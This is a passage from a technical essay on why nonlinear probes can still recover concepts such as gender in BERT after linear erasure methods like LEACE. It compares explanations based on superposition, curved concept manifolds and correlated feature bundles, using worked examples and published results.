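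Overlap does affect the other features. If w₂ lies at an angle of 10 degrees to w₁, an orthogonal projection that removes w₁ shrinks the contribution of f₂ to about 17% of its former length. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, calculated how much a linear map must stretch other vectors to avoid this damage. A linear map can remove one unit direction and leave another unchanged unless the two are identical or opposite, but if their dot product is ρ, it must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). That factor is 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and 7.1 when it is 0.99. Heavy overlap should therefore damage neighbouring features, and by itself it leaves no trace of the erased one.

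### Three directions in a plane

A small example makes it easier to see what dependence adds. Take three unit directions in a plane, each at 120° to the others:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Every pair has a dot product of −½, so the overlap is considerable. Let each feature be 1 when active and 0 otherwise, and let each be active on a third of inputs. The representation is

h = (f₁ − (f₂ + f₃)/2, (√3/2)(f₂ − f₃)).

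First suppose that the three features are independent. The class means for f₁ differ only along the first coordinate. The two coordinates have equal variance and no correlation, so LEACE is the same as the orthogonal projection and sets the first coordinate to its mean. Only the second coordinate, (√3/2)(f₂ − f₃), still varies, and it contains no information about f₁.

Suppose instead that exactly one feature is active on each input, so the representation is always w₁, w₂ or w₃. When f₁ is active, the mean is w₁. When it isn't, the mean is halfway between w₂ and w₃, at (−½, 0). The difference between these means again lies along the first coordinate, and LEACE again sets that coordinate to its mean. The second coordinate is 0 whenever f₁ is active and either √3/2 or −√3/2 whenever it isn't.

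| Case | Second coordinate is 0 | Second coordinate is √3/2 | Second coordinate is −√3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, f₁ active | 5/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Independent, f₁ inactive | 5/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Exactly one active, f₁ active | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one active, f₁ inactive | 0 | ½ | ½ |

The table gives the probability of each value. In both cases, each class has an average of 0, so linear guardedness holds. With independent features, the whole distribution is the same for both classes. With exactly one active feature, the absolute value of the second coordinate identifies the concept perfectly, and a network with two ReLU units can compute it. The directions, the frequency of each feature and the eraser are the same in both cases.

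Even an eraser with access to the labels gives this result. *LEACE* includes an "oracle" version that uses each input's label to subtract the part of the representation that a linear regression on the label predicts. For two classes, this shifts each class so that the means coincide. When exactly one of the three features is active, the shift sends w₁ to (0, 0) and the other two directions to (0, √3/2) and (0, −√3/2), as before.

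The example also depends on one feature always being active. Suppose instead that at most one of the three features is active, each with probability 10%, so 70% of inputs have none. The second coordinate is then 0 both when f₁ is active and when nothing is. Observing a 0 raises the probability that f₁ is active from 10% to only 12.5%. Mutually exclusive features that are rare depend only weakly on each other, so the exclusion gives a nonlinear probe little information. The effect is strongest for categories that always take one of several values, such as the language of a text.

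A category with only two values behaves differently again. If a network has one feature for "male" and another for "female", and exactly one of them is active for every biography, then f₂ = 1 − f₁ and

h = w₂ + f₁(w₁ − w₂).

All the variation lies along w₁ − w₂, and erasure removes all of it. So two overlapping gender features can't by themselves explain the gender information that remains in BERT after erasure. A third feature that depends on gender must also be involved.

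Some evidence suggests that overlap and dependence occur together. Samanta and colleagues trained 1,200 small autoencoders, networks that compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then try to reconstruct it, and checked whether two chosen features had nearly opposite directions. This happened in 13 of 240 runs when the two features were independent and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together. Preventing them from occurring together also made each feature slightly rarer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dependence. But it suggests that networks tend to put mutually exclusive features on a shared axis.

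Erasure leaves the least when two features point in opposite directions, though, because removing one feature's direction also removes the other's. Three directions at 120° leave more because the other two features still differ along the remaining dimension after one direction is erased. The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy models would also leave more. If exactly one of its five features is always active, erasing one feature's direction sends that feature to 0 and the other four to nonzero values.

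Dependence between features can also leave a concept recoverable when their directions don't overlap, which is the basis of the third explanation. With exact erasure, superposition can explain the recovery only if the features are dependent, and it is then not obvious what the overlap adds. The remaining possibility is that the erasure was not exact.

### When a small part of the feature remains

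Samanta and colleagues' main experiments bear on both exact and inexact removal. Their autoencoders compress 16 features into four dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. Each feature is independently present in 10% of inputs, with a value between 0.2 and 1. They trained 30 of these models with two features, A and B, fixed in opposite directions, and fitted LEACE on 16,384 samples to erase the presence of B.

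They used AUROC to measure how well the model's own output for B still separated inputs with B from inputs without it. AUROC is the probability that a random input with B scores higher than a random input without it, so guessing gives 0.5. LEACE reduced it from 0.853 to 0.502. The mean squared error for A rose from 0.0203 to 0.0440. Given the distribution of feature values, a model that always output 0 for A would have an error of about 0.041, so LEACE effectively destroyed A along with B.

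This result agrees with the calculation for independent features, but it is a limited test of that calculation. The model's output for B is a linear score followed by a ReLU, so an AUROC of 0.502 doesn't rule out that a more flexible probe could have found B after LEACE. Samanta and colleagues didn't report results from such a probe for these erased representations.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used training instead of an eraser. They started with models they had already trained to stop reporting B while keeping the encoder fixed. They then let the encoder change and trained the models for 5,000 steps to reconstruct only the other 15 features. B still appeared in the inputs, but the loss ignored the output for B. The length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. Because B is independent of the other features, its contribution to the four shared dimensions only interferes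 with reconstructing them, so training pushes it towards zero. When the researchers repeated the training with B set to zero in every input, the length of its direction stayed at exactly 0.2.

A linear probe of the resulting representations did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.508. A probe made of gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small sets of threshold rules, reached 0.718. Samanta and colleagues then added random noise to each representation. The noise's standard deviation was 10% of the typical size the representations had before the model learned to suppress B. The trees' AUROC fell to 0.506. Before B's contribution shrank, the same amount of noise had lowered their AUROC only from 0.931 to 0.915.

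| Stage | Linear probe | Trees, no noise | Trees, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before B's contribution shrank | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| After training on the other outputs | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |

The trees may detect such a small contribution by using the inputs on which none of the other 15 features is present, about 21% of the total (0.9 to the power of 15). On those inputs, the representation is exactly zero if B is absent and slightly different from zero if it is present. By a rough calculation, a probe that got all of these inputs right and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.68, not far below the trees' 0.718. A linear probe has to use the same weights for every input, so variation from the other features obscures B's small contribution. The noise removes the trees' advantage because the representation is no longer exactly zero when B and the other features are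 all absent.

Superposed, independent features can therefore leave a concept that nonlinear probes can recover and linear probes can't. This requires B's contribution to be small but not zero. Samanta and colleagues describe the tree analysis as exploratory, and the conditions favoured it: there were only 16 features, many inputs had almost nothing active, and the representations contained no noise until the researchers added it. Real text has far more features active at once, so few inputs would be free of interference from other features.

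The effect of noise also varied in models that learned their own feature directions. Samanta and colleagues trained 30 of these models, including their encoders, to suppress B. The trees' AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.777 without noise, and from 0.753 to 0.585 with noise, which is still above chance. These averages include models that represented B poorly from the start and models whose encoders may have kept more of it, so they don't show how much noise a small remainder of B could withstand in any one model.

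### What an imperfect eraser should leave

The same mechanism could operate after linear erasure if the estimate of the direction to remove is slightly wrong. We derive two predictions of this version of the superposition explanation from the effect of estimation error on the class means.

More fitting data should reduce the leftover. Let δ be the true difference between the class means, which for independent features lies along w₁, and let e be the error in its estimate. Mean projection removes the estimated direction δ + e. Since P(δ + e) = 0, what remains of the difference is

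Pδ = −Pe,

which is no longer than e itself. Because e typically shrinks as 1/√n with n examples per class, four times as much data should halve the part of the concept that escapes erasure. LEACE behaves in the same way once the coordinates have been whitened, because its projection is orthogonal there.

When the remaining contribution halves, a nonlinear probe's accuracy need not halve too, because even a tiny contribution can be readable without noise, as the trees showed. The second prediction therefore matters: a small amount of noise should make the remaining contribution unreadable.

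Suppose that f₁ is either 0 or 1, that it is independent of the other features, and that the eraser leaves it with a contribution of length ℓ. Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate. To find the best score that any probe could achieve, imagine giving it the exact values of all the other features. It could subtract their contributions, which would leave two clouds of noise with centres a distance ℓ apart. The best possible balanced accuracy for telling the clouds apart is

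Φ(ℓ / 2s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A real probe doesn't have the extra information, so it can't do better. If the noise is ten times as large as the remaining contribution, the limit is 52%.

This gives a fairly demanding test for the biographies, where the error in the estimated mean difference is only about a tenth of σ, the standard deviation of one coordinate within a class. Adding noise with a standard deviation of σ/2 would raise each coordinate's variance by only 25%. But if the information left after erasure came entirely from an imperfect eraser acting on independent features, that noise should reduce any probe's accuracy from 98.6% to at most about 54%.

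The existing results make this version unlikely for gender in BERT. The fitting sample was large, so the remaining contribution should be very small. A probe could recover nearly the whole concept from it only if the rest of the representation were close to noiseless or easy to subtract. This version is more plausible where researchers fitted the eraser on a few dozen or a few hundred examples. Naowarat and colleagues saw a related effect with linear probes when they fitted LEACE on more speakers, although the problem there was the choice of speakers as well as their number.

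If the leftover information comes from superposition with dependent features, it should disappear only on inputs chosen so that the concept varies independently of the other features. In the example with three directions and exactly one active feature, more data would change nothing because the eraser was already exact. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would hardly matter either, because the values to be told apart, 0 and ±√3/2, are about 0.87 apart.

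## The nonlinear-structure explanation: concepts that are not directions

The nonlinear-structure explanation drops the superposition explanation's assumption that every concept has a direction, however crowded the space. Training rewards a network only for its outputs, and the layers that turn a representation into an output are nonlinear, so they can use a distance from a centre or a position along a curve as well as an amount along a line. If a network stores a concept as a distance or a position along a curve, there may be no single direction to remove, and an eraser can work as designed and still leave the concept in the representation.

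Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, distinguish a weak claim, that networks encode some concepts linearly, from a strong claim, that they encode all concepts this way. They accept the weak claim and argue against the strong one. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, work with a more general picture in which each concept has a manifold, here meaning a curved set with few dimensions, such as a circle or a bent line. The representation is then

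h = g₁(m₁) + g₂(m₂) + …,

where mᵢ is the position of concept i on its manifold and gᵢ turns that position into a vector. If gᵢ(m) is always m times a fixed direction, the manifold is a straight line and we are back to linear encoding. Manifolds can overlap just as directions can, so a network could combine superposition with nonlinear structure.

### Two labels with no direction to erase

Suppose a network stores two independent features, a and b, along separate directions, and each is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest. Let the label z be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is active. The inputs with z = 1 lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those with z = 0 lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both classes have their mean at (½, ½), as in the four-quadrant picture, so LEACE returns every input unchanged. Yet a probe with two ReLU units recovers the label without error:

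z = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1).

In the ring example, one class lies on a circle of radius ½ and the other on a circle of radius 1 around the same centre, with every angle equally likely. The means are equal, so LEACE again does nothing, and INLP stops before its first projection because its first classifier finds no signal. If we project out a direction anyway, the inner points all stay between -½ and ½ on the remaining coordinate, while two thirds of the outer points fall outside that range. If the classes are equally common, a probe that checks whether the absolute value exceeds ½ is right five times in six. Removing the concept takes a second projection, which collapses the whole plane to a point.

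Neither example matches gender in BERT. A linear probe identified gender almost perfectly before erasure, but it would learn nothing from either example. The explanation requires a concept with both a linear and a nonlinear part, and we can get one by making a and b rarer. If each is independently active on 10% of inputs, the rule "a + b is more than ½" predicts z with 99% accuracy, failing only when both are active. The class means differ along the a + b direction, so LEACE removes it. That leaves a − b, which is 0 when z is 0 and either 1 or −1 when z is 1. A linear probe trained in the usual way now makes the same guess for every input, but the absolute value of a − b equals z.

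That pattern looks a lot like the one in BERT. But when features are this rare, "exactly one is active" is almost the same as "at least one is active", so the example would illustrate equally well the view that a label covers several linear features.

The extra projection that Avitan and colleagues applied after LEACE, which targets differences in covariance, is a rough test of the simplest nonlinear structures. In the ring and the fair exclusive-or, the two directions it removes span the whole plane, so it would erase either concept completely. In the language models, it left the nonlinear probe close to chance for sycophancy but well above chance for gender. One ring or one exclusive-or could therefore account for most of what the probe found about sycophancy. For gender, the structure would have to occupy more dimensions, unless sampling error made the projection miss the right plane.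 Dependent features in superposition can also leave covariance differences, so the sycophancy result fits either explanation.

### Does the network or the probe do the computing?

In the exclusive-or example, the network stores only a and b, and the probe combines them. A representation with 1,000 fair, independent, linearly readable features has 499,500 pairs of them, and a probe with two ReLU units can recover the exclusive-or of any pair, but it would be odd to conclude that the network represents all of these exclusive-ors. In their survey of superposition, Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by strength and place a successful probe near the bottom. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

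A linear probe is more informative here than a nonlinear one. Suppose a and b are fair and independent, and the representation contains only their sum along their directions, plus unrelated features. The rule "a + b is more than ½" still predicts their exclusive-or correctly on 75% of inputs. But a linear probe fitted by minimising cross-entropy would not learn this rule, because the class means are equal and so its best weights are zero. If such a probe beats a constant guess, the network must have taken a nonlinear step itself and put the result into the representation.

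Even then, linear erasure would not remove the concept. Suppose the network stores a, b and z along three separate directions. LEACE removes z's direction exactly, but a nonlinear probe can still recover z from a and b. Nothing would be left to recover if z were independent of all the other features taken together, but a and b together determine z, even though z is independent of each one alone.

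Whether the classifier or the network does the combining makes no difference to someone who wants to hide a label from a determined classifier, but it matters a good deal for explaining what is left after erasure. The nonlinearity may come from the choice of label rather than from how the network stores anything. This objection stops applying only where the network's own later layers decode the concept.

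### A feature hidden on purpose

A 2026 puzzle from BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, provides such a case. A small language model turns each short text into 384 numbers, and the puzzle's network uses them to predict which of eight properties the text has, such as being a question or mentioning a food, a colour or a country. The network is right more than 95% of the time on every property. Solvers are told that the designers hid one property from linear probes, and must work out how the network stores all eight in the 64 numbers of its second hidden layer.

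One solver trained a linear and a nonlinear probe for each property. For seven of them, the linear probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.995. For "country", it reached 0.487, which is no better than guessing, while the nonlinear probe reached 0.987. To check whether the nonlinear probe was combining other features, the solver tested "and", "or" and exclusive-or on all 21 pairs of the other seven properties. None matched the country label on more than 51.2% of texts.

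A quadratic rule fitted to the eight main axes of variation reached 0.973, and nearly all of that came from one axis, which lay close to the direction for food. The square of the food probe's score predicted country with an AUROC of 0.976. So the network uses one axis for two properties. The sign of a text's position indicates whether it mentions food, and a position near zero means that it mentions a country. The food and country labels were almost independent, with between 365 and 386 texts in each of the four combinations.

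The network outputs "country" correctly from these 64 numbers, so its later layers must read them nonlinearly, as the probe does. Erasing country with LEACE would change very little, but erasing food should destroy most of the information about country, since both depend on the same score.

There is a complication, which I think is easy to miss if one looks only at the picture of points on an axis. Let s be 1 for texts that mention food and −1 for the rest, and let x be 1 when exactly one of food and country is present and −1 otherwise. To a first approximation, a text's position on the shared axis is

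αs + βx, with α larger than β and both positive.

Texts that mention a country then lie at ±(α − β) and the others at ±(α + β), as the solver found. But this is also a sum of two linear features that share a direction, with country as their exclusive-or. Both this description and the one in terms of distance are mathematically valid. The main reason to prefer the one in terms of distance is that "mentions a food or a country, but not both" is a strange thing to call a feature.

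The puzzle also can't show how often ordinary training produces such codes. In a follow-up, the solver gave country two dimensions of its own and penalised the network whenever a linear classifier could find it there. The penalty didn't specify a shape, but the network put the texts that mention countries into two clumps with the other texts between them. The linear probe's AUROC was 0.519 and the nonlinear probe's was 0.974. Networks can therefore learn nonlinear codes when they are penalised for linear ones, but ordinary language-model training includes no such penalty.

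### Circles for days and months

The best-known evidence from ordinary language models comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024). In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they looked for irreducible features, which are multidimensional features that no rotation and shift can split into parts that are independent or never occur together. To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. They then grouped similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some groups contained the days of the week or the months, arranged in order around a circle.

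To test whether the models use these circles, they asked questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. For each question, they moved the day's representation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole representation of that word. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

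Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B does month arithmetic by ordinary addition rather than by rotating the month circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the representation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from month questions into addition prompts made it output the ordinary sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large. The circle for the answer appears only at layers 22 to 25, after the sum has formed at layer 18.

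The addition itself relies on other circles, which place each number n at an angle proportional to n and repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps. Feucht and colleagues found these circles with probes trained only on ordinary sums. Moving representations along them changed the answers about months, weekdays and hours, but the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size. These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues if the month circle supplies the input to the calculation but does not perform it.

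What does a circle imply for erasure? Engels and colleagues concede that their circles are linear in one sense, since each lies in a flat subspace of few dimensions. Whether anything survives LEACE then depends on the label. Put the seven days at equal spacing on a circle of radius 1, equally common and without noise. LEACE removes one direction of the plane for a two-valued label, and these are the positions on the axis that remains:

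| Label to erase | Days with the label | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Is it Wednesday? | 0 | ±0.43, ±0.78, ±0.97 |
| Is it the weekend? | ±0.43 | 0, ±0.78, ±0.97 |
| Which of the seven days is it? | all at the centre | all at the centre |

After erasure, a nonlinear probe can still recover either two-valued label perfectly. It can't recover the seven-valued label from the circle, because equalising the class means removes the whole plane that contains the circle. So a concept stored on a circle remains recoverable when its label is coarser than the circular structure.

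The first two rows repeat the example of three directions at 120°, with seven days instead of three features. If the circle consists of seven separate points, we can call them seven mutually exclusive linear features in superposition, and the superposition and nonlinear-structure explanations describe the same thing.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the weekday circle behaves like seven points. When they moved representations around it at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Moving halfway from one day to the next altered the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same size off the circle altered it by one to two hours. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days moved the representation towards the centre of the circle, not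 along the arc between the days.

Natural text is also much noisier than the table. Gupta and colleagues took web excerpts that ended in a weekday and found that points were typically scattered around each day's average by 0.65 times the circle's radius. Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting that shift reduced the scatter to 0.23. A probe limited to the plane would therefore make many mistakes after erasure, though one with access to the whole representation might correct for the context.

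### A curve for counting characters

Weekdays are discrete, so perhaps they were always likely to form separate points. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied a quantity with many ordered values, the number of characters so far in a line of text. Claude 3.5 Haiku has to keep track of this number to predict where lines will break in text with a fixed line width. The average representations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe can still predict the count with an R² of 0.985, which would normally suggest a single direction.

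The model uses this curve. Removing the six dimensions raised its prediction error substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the position on the curve with the average position for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues also explain why a curve would be useful. On a straight line, 150 counts with readable gaps between them need vectors of wildly different lengths, whereas a curve can keep the lengths similar. A curve also makes comparison easy. Simplify it to a circle, with count i at angle ωi and line width k at angle ωk. If the model turns one of the two vectors by a fixed angle φ, their dot product is proportional to

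cos(ω(k − i) − φ),

which peaks when a particular number of characters remains, whatever the width of the line. On a straight line the dot product would just be proportional to i times k, which says nothing about how much room is left. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that compare and move information between positions in the text, do perform such a rotation. The closest match between count and width vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.25 before one head's transformation and nearly 1 after it, at a small offset.

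However, simple names for the shape, such as "helix", are only approximate. According to *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), an idealised helix fits a base model's character-count curve with an R² of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but only 0.18 when the range extends to 300.

Of the natural cases, this is the most suggestive for erasure. A linear probe reads the count well even though the count isn't confined to one direction, and gender in BERT would need both properties for this explanation to hold. If we erased the label "more than 75 characters so far", LEACE would remove one dimension. Judging from the geometry, short and long counts would probably still occupy different places in the other five dimensions, though this has not been measured. Gender, however, has no obvious scale or cycle that could form a similar curve.

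### Codes that depend on magnitude

The recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained provide the clearest break with linear encoding. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of it. These had to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. In the smallest networks each symbol had the same direction wherever it occurred, and its position determined how strongly the network stored it. In idealised form the summary is

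h = s₁E(i₁) + s₂E(i₂) + …,

where iⱼ is the symbol at position j, E gives the symbol's vector, and the scales s₁, s₂ and so on shrink quickly. The network outputs the symbol that dominates the sum, subtracts it, and finds the next one underneath. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

They tested it by editing the summary to make the network repeat a different symbol at a chosen position. The table shows how often each kind of edit worked.

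| Edit | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a linear subspace for one position | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Replace linear subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 54% | 100% |
| Swap a symbol's vector at the scale for its position | 87% | 89% | 94% |

At width 64 only the edit based on magnitude works, so the network depends on this code. Wider networks have linear subspaces for each position, which suggests that a shortage of dimensions favours the magnitude code. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models are under similar pressure because they hold very many features in comparatively few dimensions, but didn't test any.

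This kind of code is unlikely to explain what probes find after linear erasure. Ordinary nonlinear probes, which try to predict the whole sequence at once, could not decode it, and only probes that removed one symbol at a time succeeded. In the idealised formula, equalising the means for the symbol at one position would also remove the directions of all 30 symbols, which would erase the other positions too.

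### Redescribing a curve as many sparse features

A defender of linear features can accept the circles and curves and still deny that they are anything new. Gurnee and colleagues describe the character count both as a position on a curve and as a family of ten sparse features, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. Two or three neighbouring features are active at a time, and their weighted sum follows the curve closely.

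Bhalla and colleagues found the same thing in a wider range of cases. They trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, whose representations of days, colours, temperatures and years all form curved shapes. In principle, three directions are enough to represent a shape that lies in a three-dimensional subspace, but the autoencoders used many more, most of which responded to one small region of the shape. For years, some features responded to the final digit, and so activated every ten years, while others responded to the decade. By searching for groups of features that activate together or exclude each other, the researchers also recovered shapes for political bias and for the degree of measurement error in scientific text, so curved structure is not limited to time and physical quantities.

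Probing after erasure can't show whether superposed features or nonlinear structure is the right description. The eraser and the probe depend only on where the representations lie, which is the same under both descriptions. If a curve is described as a family of sparse features, the label covers several of them, and these features depend on each other because nearby ones overlap and distant ones are mutually exclusive.

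Experiments on the space between the points are more useful. If a concept consisted of separate on-off features, moving along the curve should make the output jump, as it does for weekdays. Bhalla and colleagues report that the model's output changed smoothly as they moved between colours or between temperatures. On-off features can't explain this, but graded, overlapping features like those for character counts can. Gupta and colleagues found that their steps became smoother when they intervened close to the output. Smoothness there is weak evidence of a continuous code, because changing the representation at that point changes the prediction almost directly.

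The rotation in Claude 3.5 Haiku is stronger evidence for nonlinear structure. The curve explains with a single operation why the connections between count features and width features all share the same offset. If the rotation is instead described as a large set of separate connections, the shared offset is a coincidence. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra complexity of this longer description a "complexity tax". It is a reason to prefer the curve, but it doesn't prove that the sparse features are wrong.

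The editing results for the small recurrent networks are the hardest to reconcile with linear encoding, since swapping linear subspaces failed almost completely there. Even so, the onion formula satisfies the definition of linear encoding, because it is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each combination of symbol and position. It rules out linear accessibility because the vectors for one symbol at different positions all point in the same direction. The edits exclude only a separate subspace for each position.

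## A third explanation: one label covering several correlated linear features

A concept can survive linear erasure even if every feature has its own direction, all the directions are perpendicular and the network stores nothing nonlinearly. The label only has to cover several features that tend to occur together. For example, a biography can reveal its subject's gender through pronouns, a first name, nouns such as "mother" and, less reliably, an occupation. If the network has a separate feature for each of these, the label "gender" covers all of them, but an eraser given that one two-valued label removes only one direction.

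### A feature and its sub-feature

The smallest bundle has two members. The following example is our own derivation from the equal-means theorem, not a published result. Suppose that a network stores a concept z, which is 0 or 1, along a direction w₁, and a second feature f₂ along a perpendicular direction w₂. The second feature is a sub-feature of the first: it is active half the time when z is 1 and never when z is 0. For example, z could be "mentions an animal" and f₂ "mentions a dog". The representation is

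h = z w₁ + f₂ w₂.

Its mean is w₁ + ½w₂ when z is 1 and zero when z is 0. An affine eraser with linear part P therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when

P(w₁ + ½w₂) = 0, or Pw₁ = −½Pw₂.

Substituting this into the erased representation gives, up to a constant,

r(h) = (f₂ − z/2) Pw₂.

| Input | z | f₂ | Remaining multiple of Pw₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No animal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An animal, but no dog | 1 | 0 | −½ |
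| A dog | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The remaining value is 0 when z is 0 and ±½ when z is 1. Both classes average 0, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing, but two ReLU units can compute the absolute value and recover the concept without error.

Deleting w₁ is not enough, because f₂ also predicts z and a linear probe could still read z along w₂. The eraser also has to cancel the average effect of z on f₂, which it does by subtracting a multiple of z along w₂. In this example, LEACE makes the first coordinate constant and replaces the second with f₂ − z/2, plus a constant.

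### Larger bundles

Real cues for gender are rarely strict sub-features. Suppose instead that f₂ is active on 60% of inputs when z is 1 and on 40% when z is 0. The same steps leave (f₂ − 0.2z)Pw₂. The coefficient of Pw₂ is 0 or 1 when z is 0, and −0.2 or 0.8 when z is 1, so without noise a probe could still recover z perfectly. The shift of 0.2 equals the difference between the two activation rates, so less noise is needed to hide the shift when the correlation is weaker.

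After erasure, a correlated feature can still be used to recover the label only if the label affects the spread or shape of the feature's values, not just their mean. This is always true of an on-off feature whose activation rate depends on the label. But if f₂ were a graded quantity equal to z/2 plus noise unrelated to z, the eraser would cancel the z/2 and leave only the noise.

When a label covers more features, more information about it can remain after erasure. Suppose the label has no direction of its own and covers only a set of on-off features whose directions are perpendicular. Each feature matches the label on 90% of inputs, and the features are independent within each class. The class means differ equally along every feature's direction, so LEACE removes the average of the features and leaves each feature's deviation from that average. If the classes are equally common and there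 is no noise, the best possible accuracies are as follows.

| Features in the bundle | Linear probe before erasure | Nonlinear probe after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.2% | 60.8% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| 20 | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| 30 | 100.0% | 97.9% |

When the label is 1, most features are active and the few inactive ones lie far below the average, whereas when it is 0, most are inactive and the few active ones lie far above it. A nonlinear probe can detect whether the exceptions lie above or below the average. It has to guess only when all the features agree, because every deviation is then 0, even though gender was most obvious on these inputs before erasure.

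The last row looks much like the result for gender in BERT, where accuracy was 99.4% before LEACE and 98.6% after. The resemblance is loose, because real features are noisy and cues such as "he" and "his" are far from independent within a class. The example could also explain why the extra projection that Avitan and colleagues applied after LEACE left so much gender information in place. Every feature in the example has the same variance in both classes, so the covariance matrices match, and a projection aimed at covariance differences would remove nothing.

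### Perpendicular features form the same triangle

The earlier example of three overlapping directions in a plane also left a concept recoverable, but the overlap was not the cause. We can see this by placing three features on perpendicular axes, with exactly one active on each input. The representation is then (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), each a third of the time. Subtracting the mean turns the first point into (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), and the others follow the same pattern. Each centred point has length √(2/3), about 0.82, and any two are 120° apart (cosine −½).

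This is the same triangle, slightly smaller and in three-dimensional space. LEACE centres the data first, so it produces the same result. Inputs with the first feature land at 0, and the others land at about ±0.71, compared with ±0.87 in the plane.

Trained networks seem to arrange related categories in roughly this way. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied 44 vision and language models and represented each category, such as "mammal" or "dog", by the average of its members. The step from a parent category to a child was close to perpendicular to the parent, as in the sub-feature example. The cosine between steps from the same parent to two different children averaged about −0.30. If a parent were exactly at the centre of k equally spaced children, the cosine would be −1/(k − 1), which is −½ for three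 children and −⅓ for four.

This geometry can arise without a sophisticated network. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derived it from the tendency of words that are close in a hierarchy, such as "tree" and "plant", to appear near each other in text. Their theory predicts that the main axes of variation separate broad categories first and finer ones later. They found this pattern in word2vec, a method similar to GloVe, and in the output word vectors of the language model Gemma 2B.

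*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such findings of perpendicular directions and regular shapes are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. This weakens the findings as evidence that a network has learned a hierarchy, but it matters less for erasure. The sub-feature derivation requires only that w₁ and w₂ point in different directions and that the features depend on each other, so it holds even if w₁ and w₂ aren't perpendicular.

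Feature directions may overlap because the features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress 12 artificial features whose correlations ran in a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the networks arranged the features around a circle. With six to ten, they arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12 they made all their directions perpendicular. In one of their Wikipedia networks, with 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, no two months had perpendicular directions, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. In wider versions of these networks, the months became nearly perpendicular, while Roman numerals did so only at greater widths.

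The months are correlated in the text regardless of the network's width. If the information left after erasure comes from correlated features, it should therefore persist even in networks wide enough to keep the features apart, whereas if it depends on superposition, it should shrink as the network gets wider.

Related features can carry much of the information about a label. The same networks reconstructed "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members with an R² above 0.5 in ordinary passages, but close to zero when the word appeared alone. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the test passages that mentioned it. An eraser that targets "mentions the Beatles" therefore has to account for those other words too.

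### Gender as a bundle of cues

Evidence that the gender label covers several correlated features predates INLP. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two sets of word vectors from which other researchers had tried to remove gender bias. For one set, they had projected out a gender direction computed from ten pairs of gendered words. For the other, they had trained the vectors to concentrate gender in the last coordinate and then dropped that coordinate.

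Gonen and Goldberg set aside words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". From the rest, they took the 500 words that leaned furthest towards "he" before debiasing and the 500 that leaned furthest towards "she", and had a clustering algorithm sort them into two groups without seeing the labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on another 4,000. Figures in brackets are for vectors without debiasing.

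| Test | Direction projected out | Gender coordinate dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender bias | 92.5% (99.9%) | 85.6% (100%) |
| Classifier accuracy on other words | 88.88% (98.25%) | 96.53% (98.65%) |

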